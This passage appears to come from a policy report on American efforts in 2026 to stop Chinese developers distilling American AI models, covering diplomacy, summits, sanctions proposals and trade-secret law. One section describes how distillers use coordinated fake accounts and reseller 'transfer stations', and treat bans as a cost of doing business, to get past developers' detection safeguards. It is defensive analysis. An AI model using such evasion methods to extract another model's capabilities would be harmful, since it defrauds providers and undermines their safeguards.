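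Chinese commentators had a stronger complaint about the American evidence. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) objected that the agencies had made accusations without proof. They quoted Liu Wei, a researcher at a Beijing university, who said Washington was forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military to justify sanctions. The agencies had claimed only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but they had not shown how they knew, so China could reject that claim along with the rest.

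The charge of double standards is only partly convincing. The ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Fudan University's example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, so nobody needed false accounts to get it. It was embarrassing that Anysphere did not mention at first that it had used Kimi, but that is a different offence from evading a provider's restrictions.

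Fudan University's other example, which is harder to dismiss, is Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading about 7 million pirated books to train its models. When a company with that record complains that others train on its work without permission, foreign governments may see a dispute between rivals who both disregard the principle. American developers can answer that the authors could sue and received a settlement, while they themselves have no comparable way to recover anything from a company in China. That reply is fair, but it supports a request for legal remedies better than it supports an accusation of theft.

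### The Washington summit

By July, observers expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda for Xi's September visit to Washington, according to Asia Times (2026). The two governments planned talks on AI security a few days before the visit. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) lists three topics for these talks: monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, a proposal that laboratories police themselves and share data on threats, and the American allegations about distillation.

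Khalid argued that both governments had an interest in the first two topics, while the third was a grievance. He predicted that the United States would leave with nothing if the grievance set the tone. He thought American negotiators were trying to use the accusation as leverage over market access and data, which he considered a mistake because China would not trade away technological self-sufficiency. As evidence, he cited Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had finally allowed their sale.

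The outcome fits his forecast fairly well, though it can't prove he had the reason right. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that in the talks before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chief American negotiator, focused on a channel for AI incidents. The United States got the channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

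China's list of results, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but keeps the term "artificial intelligence". Foreign minister Wang Yi added that the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Wang gave no sign that he meant covert distillation, though an American official could argue that it is a misuse of AI.

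Press accounts of the two governments' statements do not mention distillation, training data or trade secrets. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers both statements in some detail, including China's agreement to import 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. American negotiators may have dropped the subject to protect the rest of the deal, or raised it and failed to agree on any wording, but the published record does not show which.

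The White House did not say what counts as an incident for the new channel. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The theft of a leading model's weights could arguably qualify. A company quietly collecting a model's answers for months would fit much less naturally with a hotline meant to stop a sudden crisis from escalating.

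### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the new dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, keep the technology under human control, and warn each other of serious incidents. Reuters' account of the speech does not mention distillation.

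Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter, with a brief hug and some hand-holding, despite unresolved disputes over technology. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit of Asia-Pacific economies, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An understanding that depends on two people may not outlast them, which may be why the 2015 pledge lapsed.

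The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this rule to "any military decisions" that AI makes in one description and to major military operations in another. The second version would leave out many decisions about surveillance or individual targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent also said that the presidents did not discuss the spying allegations then surrounding the American chipmaker Nvidia. China had called those allegations groundless.

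### Why the appeals achieved so little

The two governments had a shared interest in each of these agreements, which helps to explain why they reached them but made no such progress on distillation. An AI accident or a misread military signal could hurt either country, and no company in either one loses money because a general has to approve a strike. The difficulty of verifying a promise about distillation can't alone explain the failure, because neither government can inspect how the other's army uses AI. Vague terms can't explain it either, because the two governments set up an incident channel without defining an incident.

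A limit on distillation would benefit the United States more than China. American companies sell access to closed models and want to control how customers use the output. Leading Chinese developers give away many of their models, so they have less output to protect. China would lose a cheap source of training material and gain little unless the United States offered something else in return, and there is no public sign that it did.

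The timing of American chip rules made the request even less attractive to China. The Commerce Department tightened Chinese developers' access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. From Beijing's perspective, Washington was restricting chips while objecting to distillation, one of the main ways of coping without them. An American official would reply that Washington objects to distillation because it undercuts the chip restrictions, which may be good strategy but gives China no reason to agree.

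Disagreement over what counts as theft was probably the next most important obstacle. In 2015 both governments could name the forbidden act, but in 2026 the United States objected to a practice that American companies also use. American courts have not yet applied the laws it invoked to this practice, and it sometimes used "distillation" as shorthand for the abuse. Beijing reportedly made defining terms together its first condition for the September talks. This may have been a delaying tactic, but it was also a reasonable request where distillation was concerned.

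The Chinese ministry calls distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", which makes it a matter between companies. A promise modelled on the 2015 text would therefore cover almost none of the conduct the United States complains about. Washington needs China to police its own companies, which is much more to ask, because China would have to carry out investigations, penalise some of its most admired businesses, and implicitly admit that the accusations were right.

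The United States also had other priorities at the Washington summit, where it was trying to restore shipments of rare earths, the metals that China had restricted in response to American tariffs, and to extend a trade truce. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone networks, because officials feared damaging a trade deal. China had little reason to expect Washington to risk the deal over chatbot answers when it would not do so over the phone records of much of the country. Xi had faced sanctions that seemed imminent in 2015, but in 2026 his government was better placed to threaten retaliation.

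Trump's remarks about spying fit this pattern, though they probably reflected it more than they caused it. A president who had made stopping theft a priority would have been less likely to dismiss it on the flight home. The remarks will matter more if the United States ever accuses China of hacking an AI developer for its private data, because the difference between security spying and commercial theft would be central to such a case.

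### What the appeals may have done besides persuading China

An appeal can be useful even if the accused government refuses it. The State Department's stated aims for the April campaign were to warn other countries about distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". If much of the campaign served these aims, it is a mistake to judge it by whether China changed its behaviour.

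The warning to third countries does not seem to have worked, at least in its first months. Chen and Li cite industry data showing that Chinese models had higher weekly usage than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, for 19 weeks in a row up to 6 September. That implies the run began on 27 April, the Monday after the State Department sent its cable. The cable surely didn't cause the run, and a likelier reason is the low price of DeepSeek's V4 model, which was released in preview on the same day as the cable. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers rather than governments, but officials don't seem to have been much more cautious. In July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones.

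A more plausible argument is that appeals prepare the way for penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) discusses the White House memo alongside a bill that a House committee had approved the day before. The bill would require a public list of companies responsible for extracting models and authorise sanctions against them. A government that has complained privately, protested publicly and then published its accusations can more easily present sanctions to its allies and its own courts as a last resort. American policy followed a similar path before 2015, when two years of protests and publicity preceded the threat of sanctions, though the early protests looked useless at the time.

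Both sides also learn from appeals. The United States learned in Chengdu that Chinese regulators accept, at least in principle, that some collection of model output could be theft. It could test this by presenting the regulators with a case of clear deception and asking them to act. China learned that the Commerce Department would call the problem theft in a working-level meeting as well as in public. This knowledge doesn't restrain anyone by itself, and if penalties never follow, Beijing may also learn that it can safely ignore the complaints.

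### The argument over continued dialogue

Some former American officials favour talking to China about AI even without an agreement in sight. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described dialogue as national "self-preservation". She argued that talks show the United States where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it is failing. She added that a country that stays away loses the chance to learn what its rival's vulnerabilities are, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

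Chu's case is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on China keeping any promise. But it justifies diplomacy as a way to gather intelligence, which gives Chinese officials the same reason to attend and a reason to say as little as possible. It also offers little reassurance to a developer that wants to protect its data.

Regular working-level talks may offer more hope. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more durable than the presidents' personal diplomacy. Such talks might help with distillation because the disagreement is partly technical. Engineers and lawyers could distinguish fake accounts and stolen reasoning from ordinary research more easily than two presidents could in a short meeting. The year's only known hint of movement came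 from a working-level meeting, in Chengdu.

Some doubt that talks can settle much. CSIS thinks leaders' meetings that favour appearances over substance are poorly suited to technology disputes, and recommends that the United States first decide its own positions on AI and cyber threats. Kratsios, who wrote the April memo, supports dialogue but warned after the September summit that it must not "drift toward global governance", and said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump was also reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

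This attitude limits what Washington can ask for. The G20 is an obvious place to propose a rule against stealing AI training data, because it adopted a similar rule against commercial hacking in 2015. The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time that year. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so it would have to explain why the only AI rule it wanted would protect its own companies.

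## Blocking and penalties compared with appeals

While American officials were appealing to China, American AI companies were making their models harder to copy, and Washington was debating penalties. Blocking has a better record than appeals so far. Reuters reported in November 2026 that company safeguards had helped delay a leading Chinese model, though only one unnamed person linked the delay to the safeguards. The appeals produced no commitment. Penalties for distillation are harder to judge because the United States had apparently not imposed any on a Chinese developer by early December.

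| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Company safeguards | In use | Part of the delay to one Chinese model |
| Chip rule | In force since 19 November | Delays expected, none confirmed |
| Entity List | Used over chips and military links | None on distillation |
| Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee in April | None |
| Declared deterrence policy | Proposed in July | None |

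### How developers try to block distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of how hard it is to tell distillers from ordinary customers. A request for the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning is harmless on its own. But when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, someone is probably building a training set.

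Anthropic built software to spot such patterns and find accounts acting together. It tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had often abused, and shared technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It was also working on ways to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. OpenAI also added protections and saw distillers change their methods in response, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended similar measures, including detecting distillation, altering answers for suspected distillers and sharing intelligence, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

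CNAS sorts the available clues into what a customer asks, who the customer claims to be, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. A Chinese developer that goes through a transfer station can disguise most of these, but not the questions, because the model has to process them.

Even so, no single company sees all the questions. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, which promises not to share their inputs or the model's answers with Claude's developer. If a distiller spreads requests across several services, each service sees only some of them. American companies also worry that pooling what they see might break antitrust or communications privacy law. CNAS wants the government to clarify the law and companies to compare "hashes" of suspicious prompts, short codes that show a match without revealing the text.

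Bans alone seem mainly to make distillation more expensive. The reseller CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes one case of distillation from the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) may describe the same case. It reports that a senior official accused Moonshot of using Fable to build Kimi K3.

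Stricter filters also catch more innocent customers. In an invented example, 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and its filter catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of everyone else. The filter would flag 950 distillers and about 5,000 innocent customers. Innocent customers who are banned can at least complain, but if the developer instead quietly gives flagged accounts worse answers, a researcher may never find out why an experiment failed.

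### Z.AI's late model

By November, safeguards against distillation seem to have become more effective. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report of 26 November, published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

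The explanation is plausible if Z.AI relied on GPT-5.5 as heavily as the September advisory alleged. But GLM-5.5 is planned to have roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about four times as many as the model behind its predecessor, and a project of that size can fall behind for many reasons. People close to a late project may also prefer to blame American obstruction rather than their own engineering. And Z.AI was still making progress, releasing GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three to four times as large.

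A missed release date is also a poor measure of how much a company has lost. If Z.AI can't collect answers from American models, it might buy more expert-written data, which would be a good outcome for American developers, or try to obtain private datasets through hackers or insiders, which would be a much worse one. Filters on a model's output don't protect files on a supplier's server, such as those that hackers claimed to have taken from Mercor.

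### The chip rule of 19 November

A new Commerce Department rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It uses a licence requirement to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Those data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia processors without importing them.

According to the person who mentioned the safeguards, Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the chip rule could push it into early 2027 or later. The safeguards may explain part of the delay that had already happened. The rule's effect is a forecast, because the rule had been in force for only a week, which was too soon to measure it. Moonshot's estimate is also a forecast. The company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses overseas computing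 power entirely.

Uren considers chip restrictions the most effective tool the United States has. He points out that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late after the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips. This is evidence that scarce chips slow Chinese AI, but not that they make Chinese companies take less data. The new rule applies whether or not a Chinese company distils American models, so, like the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, it gives no company a reason to stop distilling them.

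A chip shortage could encourage distillation or limit it. Scarcity makes each answer taken from another developer's model more valuable, but Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, and CNAS adds that a shortage limits how much distilled material a developer can train on.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main proposal in Congress for penalties is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would publicly name distillers and authorise sanctions against them. According to CNAS, the State Department would base the public list on regular assessments of distillation campaigns. A committee of several departments would then have to decide formally whether each company belongs on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people to whom American exports need a licence. The sanctions could freeze a company's American assets and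 forbid Americans to deal with it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but it seems to have made little progress since. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

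Critics accept the bill's aim but think it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a company could in effect widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The report suggests covering only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. It also calls for protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. These changes would narrow the law but make it easier to defend abroad, because other governments already recognise account fraud as an offence.

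Congress is also considering help with blocking. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears that rivals find it cheapest to stay six to twelve months behind American companies and copy them for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary model sharing. American diplomats could also use that definition in talks with China.

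### How the United States has used the Entity List

The US government can, under existing law, put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to meet this standard.

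The listings so far have had other grounds. In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, for helping to modernise China's military. In June 2026 *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The case against DeepSeek concerned support for China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

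The administration did use the list over chips, days after the Shenzhen meeting. It added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the administration did not allege in the rule that any diversion took place. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, which was accused of distillation in the September advisory but was not added to the list.

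Z.AI's record suggests that a listing would not be enough to stop distillation. If the September advisory is right, the company distilled GPT-5.5 more than a year after it was listed. CNAS identifies a legal gap that helps explain this. The Commerce Department doesn't treat a model's answers, or cloud computing in general, as exports that need a licence. A listing may make American companies more careful about their customers, but it might not forbid them to answer a listed company's questions. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would close the gap. But Z.AI is not a fair test of a penalty for distillation, because the United States listed it for other reasons and did not offer to remove it if it stopped copying.

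### The case for imposing costs

Just Security and CNAS both argue that blocking leaves the underlying problem in place. A company whose accounts are banned opens new ones and faces no further penalty. In the deterrence model set out earlier, safeguards make an attempt harder and less likely to succeed, but the expected penalty stays near zero.

Just Security proposes to raise it in three steps:

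1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety.
2. The president declares a national emergency over the taking of AI capabilities, and uses emergency powers to stop American cloud companies from supplying computing power for training to the three. Sanctions also fall on the executives and engineers involved and on the resellers who ran the false accounts.
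3. If the companies still don't stop, the government freezes their assets. Foreign cloud companies then have to choose between serving them and risking sanctions themselves.

Each step would come with conditions for reversing it, such as a verifiable commitment to end the campaigns and dismantle the fake accounts. CNAS proposes freezing the resellers' assets first, and the Chinese developers' assets only if the developers continued the campaigns. This seems sensible, because the resellers are easier to accuse of fraud and Beijing takes less pride in them, though they can reappear under new names. The two proposals are not independent, because CNAS's plan draws on work at the Law Reform Institute, and one of that work's co-authors also wrote the Just Security article.

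### What penalties could cost

Retaliation is the most serious risk. In June, after the United States expanded a list of companies it links to China's military industry, China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) lists the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth among them. Just Security recommends adding the Chinese developers to such lists, but acknowledges that the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. It suggests announcing clear conditions for reversal and preparing for shortages. That may limit the damage, but China could still see restricting rare earths as an easy way to retaliate for sanctions on its best-known AI companies.

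Penalties would also affect people who have copied nothing. Many businesses outside China use models from the accused companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer some of these models on their cloud services. Just Security expects little disruption from an Entity List decision but more from the later steps. Researchers worry that a law based on terms of service might not distinguish a university study from a company's use of false accounts.

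The evidence is also stronger against some companies than others. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the three companies' 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that all the exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. If DeepSeek's were of average length, they came to between 1.4 and 3.6 billion, which is less than the 6.4 billion tokens it is thought to have used in one stage of training R1. CNAS concludes that the extracted total would be orders of magnitude larger than the R1 figure even if divided among the three companies, but an equal third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. OpenAI has separate evidence against DeepSeek, but on Anthropic's figures the case for penalties is much stronger against MiniMax, a less famous company.

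Although a low legal standard makes it easier to act on such evidence, it also makes it harder to persuade others. Gekker and colleagues think the American government can usually work out who was behind a major cyber operation, but has more difficulty proving it publicly.

Finally, governments can trade penalties for concessions on other issues. The United States held back the June listings to protect relations with Beijing. As part of its trade truce with China, it also suspended a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The suspension matters because Kharon, a risk intelligence company, has found listed Chinese companies setting up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Holding back a penalty can be useful, as when the sanctions that Obama threatened in 2015 helped to obtain a pledge on the conduct at issue. In 2026, however,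 Washington held back while it sought concessions on trade, and Beijing could reasonably conclude that offering such concessions is enough to avoid penalties for distillation.

The Model Theft Act might not change this. It would require the interagency committee to rule on each company, but in June such a panel had already decided and the administration didn't act.

### Whether pressure replaces diplomacy

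Blocking can partly replace diplomacy because it doesn't require Beijing to agree on what counts as theft. It could also make an agreement easier to reach. If safeguards already stop most distillation, China gives up less by promising to restrain its companies. But the United States would also need that promise less, and might not offer much in return.

Penalties depend on diplomacy more than blocking does, because a company or government has to know what would trigger a penalty and what would end it before it can change its behaviour accordingly. CNAS therefore wants the State Department to follow a sanctions order with a formal message to Beijing and direct notice to the accused developers, naming the forbidden conduct and the next step. The American officials in Chengdu are not known to have threatened any penalty. Nobody knows whether a threat would have changed China's response, but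 without one China had little reason to offer more than it did.

Diplomacy might also work better on other governments. CNAS scanned the internet for software commonly used by transfer stations, the resellers in this trade, and found unusually high concentrations in Hong Kong and Singapore. It recommends asking the places that host them to enforce their own laws and offering technical help. Hong Kong is under Beijing's control, but Singapore has no obvious stake in defending the trade. American officials could ask it to act against the sale of fraudulent accounts without settling whether distillation is theft.

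Gekker and colleagues propose a broader policy in their July agenda for AI security. The United States would write a detailed, largely secret plan for responding to theft or sabotage of its AI companies' assets. It would also publish a shorter, deliberately less specific warning that commits it to consequences such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. They argue that foreign governments may now see little risk in attacking these companies because the United States has never said how it would respond. No office is currently responsible for preparing such a policy.

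A published warning costs little and requires no new technology, but it has to be believable. If the United States had issued one in early 2026 and then shelved the DeepSeek listing in June, it might have been worse off than if it had said nothing. Gekker and colleagues recognise the tension between firm commitments and flexibility. They also warn that publicly naming AI assets as strategic could advertise their value and vulnerability. But a declared policy might make it more embarrassing for an administration to trade a penalty away, which could be its main benefit.

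The government would also have to decide what the warning covers. Gekker and colleagues' examples of hostile acts are the theft of model weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks through suppliers, and coercion of staff. If a state hacked a company like Mercor for its customers' private training data, that would easily fit this list, but letting its companies use false accounts to collect a model's answers for distillation would not. If the warning left out distillation, Beijing might conclude that Washington would tolerate it.

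## Whether a mutual promise about AI training data could hold

In the 2026 appeals, Washington asked Beijing for restraint and is not known to have offered any in return. Under a mutual promise, both governments would show restraint. The table compares the main precedents on the conditions that seem most likely to determine whether such a promise lasts.

| Case | Pressure behind the request | Clarity of the banned act | Could victims detect it? | Control over those doing it | What each side stood to lose without a deal | How long restraint lasted |
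|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China pledge, 2015 | Indictments and threatened sanctions | Clear on method, vague on purpose | Often | Strong over army units, weaker over others | China: sanctions, a smooth summit. US: secrets | At least a year or two |
| Pledges to US allies and the G20, 2015–17 | Little | Much the same | Sometimes | Much the same | China: little. Partners: secrets | Unknown; accusations by 2018 |
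| US–China trade agreement, 2020 | Tariffs | Detailed, but aimed at companies and individuals | Insiders more easily than hackers | Courts and police over companies | China: more tariffs. US: export sales | Legal changes remain; no known fall in hacking |
| US copyright for foreign authors, 1891 | Mainly from American authors and publishers | Very clear | Easily | Courts over publishers | Both: authors' royalties abroad | Permanent |
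| American appeals, 2026 | Talk of sanctions | Disputed | Partly, from providers' logs | Beijing could police companies but apparently hadn't | China: little, unless sanctions followed. US: more model output | No promise |

There is no good evidence that a request alone changed a state's behaviour in any of these cases. China reduced its hacking when it faced sanctions and Xi was already disciplining the army, and Congress protected British authors once American publishers wanted the same law. There was some pressure in 2026 too. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that Bessent warned in July of possible sanctions on Chinese ventures that engaged in intellectual property theft. No sanctions for distillation are known to have followed.

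The cases differ most in how long restraint lasted. The copyright bargain survived because breaches were easy to see and because Americans would have lost British royalties by breaking it. The 2015 pledge had strong pressure behind it but gave China little continuing benefit. These five cases can't show which condition matters most, because there are so few and they aren't independent. The allied pledges copied the American one, and China was the state under pressure in four of the five.

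The case for a mutual promise about training data rests on five premises: both sides hold data worth protecting, they can define what the promise forbids, victims can notice a breach and identify who did it, governments control the people who take data, and breaking the promise harms a state more than it helps.

### What Chinese developers have to protect

China's law increasingly treats AI data as valuable property. Quan describes the Supreme People's Court's August 2025 fingertip-recognition judgment as the court's first ruling that AI training code and databases can be trade secrets. New rules from China's market regulator, in force since June 2026, explicitly list data and algorithms. According to DLA Piper's *China Strengthens Trade Secret Protections* (2026), they also cover failed experimental data. Protecting such data helps AI developers because a rival who learns which training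 examples did not help can skip much of the trial and error.

Chinese authorities have punished people who take such secrets from technology companies. DLA Piper describes a criminal case in which a former department head at a chip company set up a competitor, recruited more than a dozen colleagues to it, and took radio-chip technology with an assessed licensing value of 317 million yuan (about $44 million). The court convicted all 14 defendants and imposed prison terms of up to six years.

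Cases about AI itself have brought smaller penalties. In August 2026, a Beijing district fined an offender 100,000 yuan, the minimum under the new rules, after an employee of a short-drama dubbing company copied the company's in-house AI software, cracked the accompanying database and used both in a new business. The newspaper report *北京首例AIGC领域商业秘密行政处罚案公布* (北京青年报, 2026) calls this Beijing's first trade-secret penalty in generative AI.

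Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, won a similar dispute in 2025. It had used artists' drawings paired with real images to train a model that turned users' photos into cartoon characters. A competitor then released a model with nearly the same structure and parameters. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court protected Douyin's model under unfair competition law, though not under copyright.

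All of these were disputes within China, so Chinese courts could settle them without any promise from Washington. Beijing would gain from a mutual promise only if it expected Americans to steal from Chinese companies, and it has publicly accused them of doing so. In December 2024, China's national cyber emergency centre blamed a suspected US intelligence agency for hacking two Chinese technology companies to steal trade secrets, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks*. Global Times' *Chinese FM urges US to stop wrongdoing after cyberattacks revealed* reports that the foreign ministry repeated the complaint the next month and urged Washington to stop. In April 2026, the Ministry of State Security publicised cases of insiders leaking chip technology, according to Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain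 risks*.

These accusations are weak evidence of what Beijing fears, because they also help it deflect American accusations. When the ministry accused the NSA in October 2025 of hacking China's national time service, it added that the United States "is accusing others of what it does itself", according to Fortune (2025). The United States says it doesn't steal secrets for its companies. If Chinese officials privately believe this, they would gain almost nothing from an American promise not to do it.

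Leading Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, but this doesn't publish the data used to train them. If Chinese labs really spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on expert-written data, they still have something to lose. Both sides therefore hold data worth protecting, but China probably values American restraint less than the United States values China's. Beijing may accept a promise that requires a small sacrifice, but not a large one.

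### One dataset for armies and companies

The two governments could define the forbidden methods fairly easily, because Chinese law already does so. China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026) translates the new rules, which forbid obtaining secrets by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion or electronic intrusion. Their examples include entering a company's servers, email or cloud storage without permission, bribing its current or former employees, and using job offers to induce people to break a duty of secrecy. American negotiators could propose the same wording, which Beijing could hardly dismiss as a foreign standard.

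Courts have also made progress on deciding which data to protect. *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies* (Wu, 2024) draws a three-part test from a Chinese case about a dataset. A public dataset counts as a copyrighted compilation if its selection or arrangement is original. A dataset that specialists can't readily obtain can be a trade secret. A public dataset without an original arrangement may still have some protection under unfair competition law. A private set of expert answers would fall under the trade-secret rule, so a treaty could cover it without covering everything a crawler finds on the web.

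Commercial theft is much harder to separate from military spying. Suppose a developer commissions 5,000 practice tasks in which a model has to find and repair a flaw in a program. The developer wants to improve its coding assistant, but an army could use the same tasks to train a model that finds flaws in an enemy's networks. The 2015 wording forbids stealing the file for a company but not for an army, and the victim sees the same intrusion either way.

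The US and Chinese governments each have grounds to see the other's AI data as a military matter. Lin (2026), in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, told a US congressional commission that China has a state-directed programme to turn data into intelligence, economic leverage, better AI and an advantage in wartime decisions. Lin runs a technology company and was describing a rival state. American AI developers also work with their own military. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. They also cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Khalid cites a June 2026 report that the NSA was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive hacking and that about half a dozen of the company's engineers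 were working at the agency.

A Chinese intelligence officer could therefore steal Anthropic's training data and sincerely describe the theft as research on a weapon. A new promise as vague about this as the 2015 pledge would probably erode in the same way.

The governments could remove the problem by banning all hacking of AI developers, whatever its purpose. But each would then have to stop spying on companies that supply the other's armed forces, which neither is likely to accept. A more realistic rule would allow the spying but forbid passing the results to any company that sells AI. Compliance would then depend on what a government did with the data rather than why it took it. But an army that buys its models from commercial developers would still have a military reason to give them the data.

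Article 15 of China's new rules contains a related exemption. Giving trade secrets to state bodies generally does not count as infringement if it is done lawfully to protect national security. A mutual promise would need to exclude data that the state then hands to companies. Even a carefully drafted ban would be weakest for the datasets that both armies and companies most want, though it could cover plain commercial theft.

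### Noticing a theft that leaves the original behind

Copying a dataset leaves the owner's version untouched, but a model trained on the copy may provide evidence of the copying. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide whose China chapter comes from Zhao's law firm, describes how the Supreme People's Court relied on such evidence in the fingertip case. The owner could not see its competitor's code, so the court had both products tested on the same material. Their answers matched closely, including some of their mistakes, and the court inferred that the competitor had used the owner's algorithm and training data. The court also found it implausible that the competitor had built an equivalent model within two months of its founding, as it claimed, when the owner had needed 19 months.

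Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, since two good products should often both be right. Suppose each product misreads 50 of 1,000 test words. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both misread only two or three of the same words. If they share 40 and give the same wrong reading each time, they probably have a common source. Some words are hard for every product, so a careful tester would also count how many mistakes the suspect product shares with unrelated competitors.

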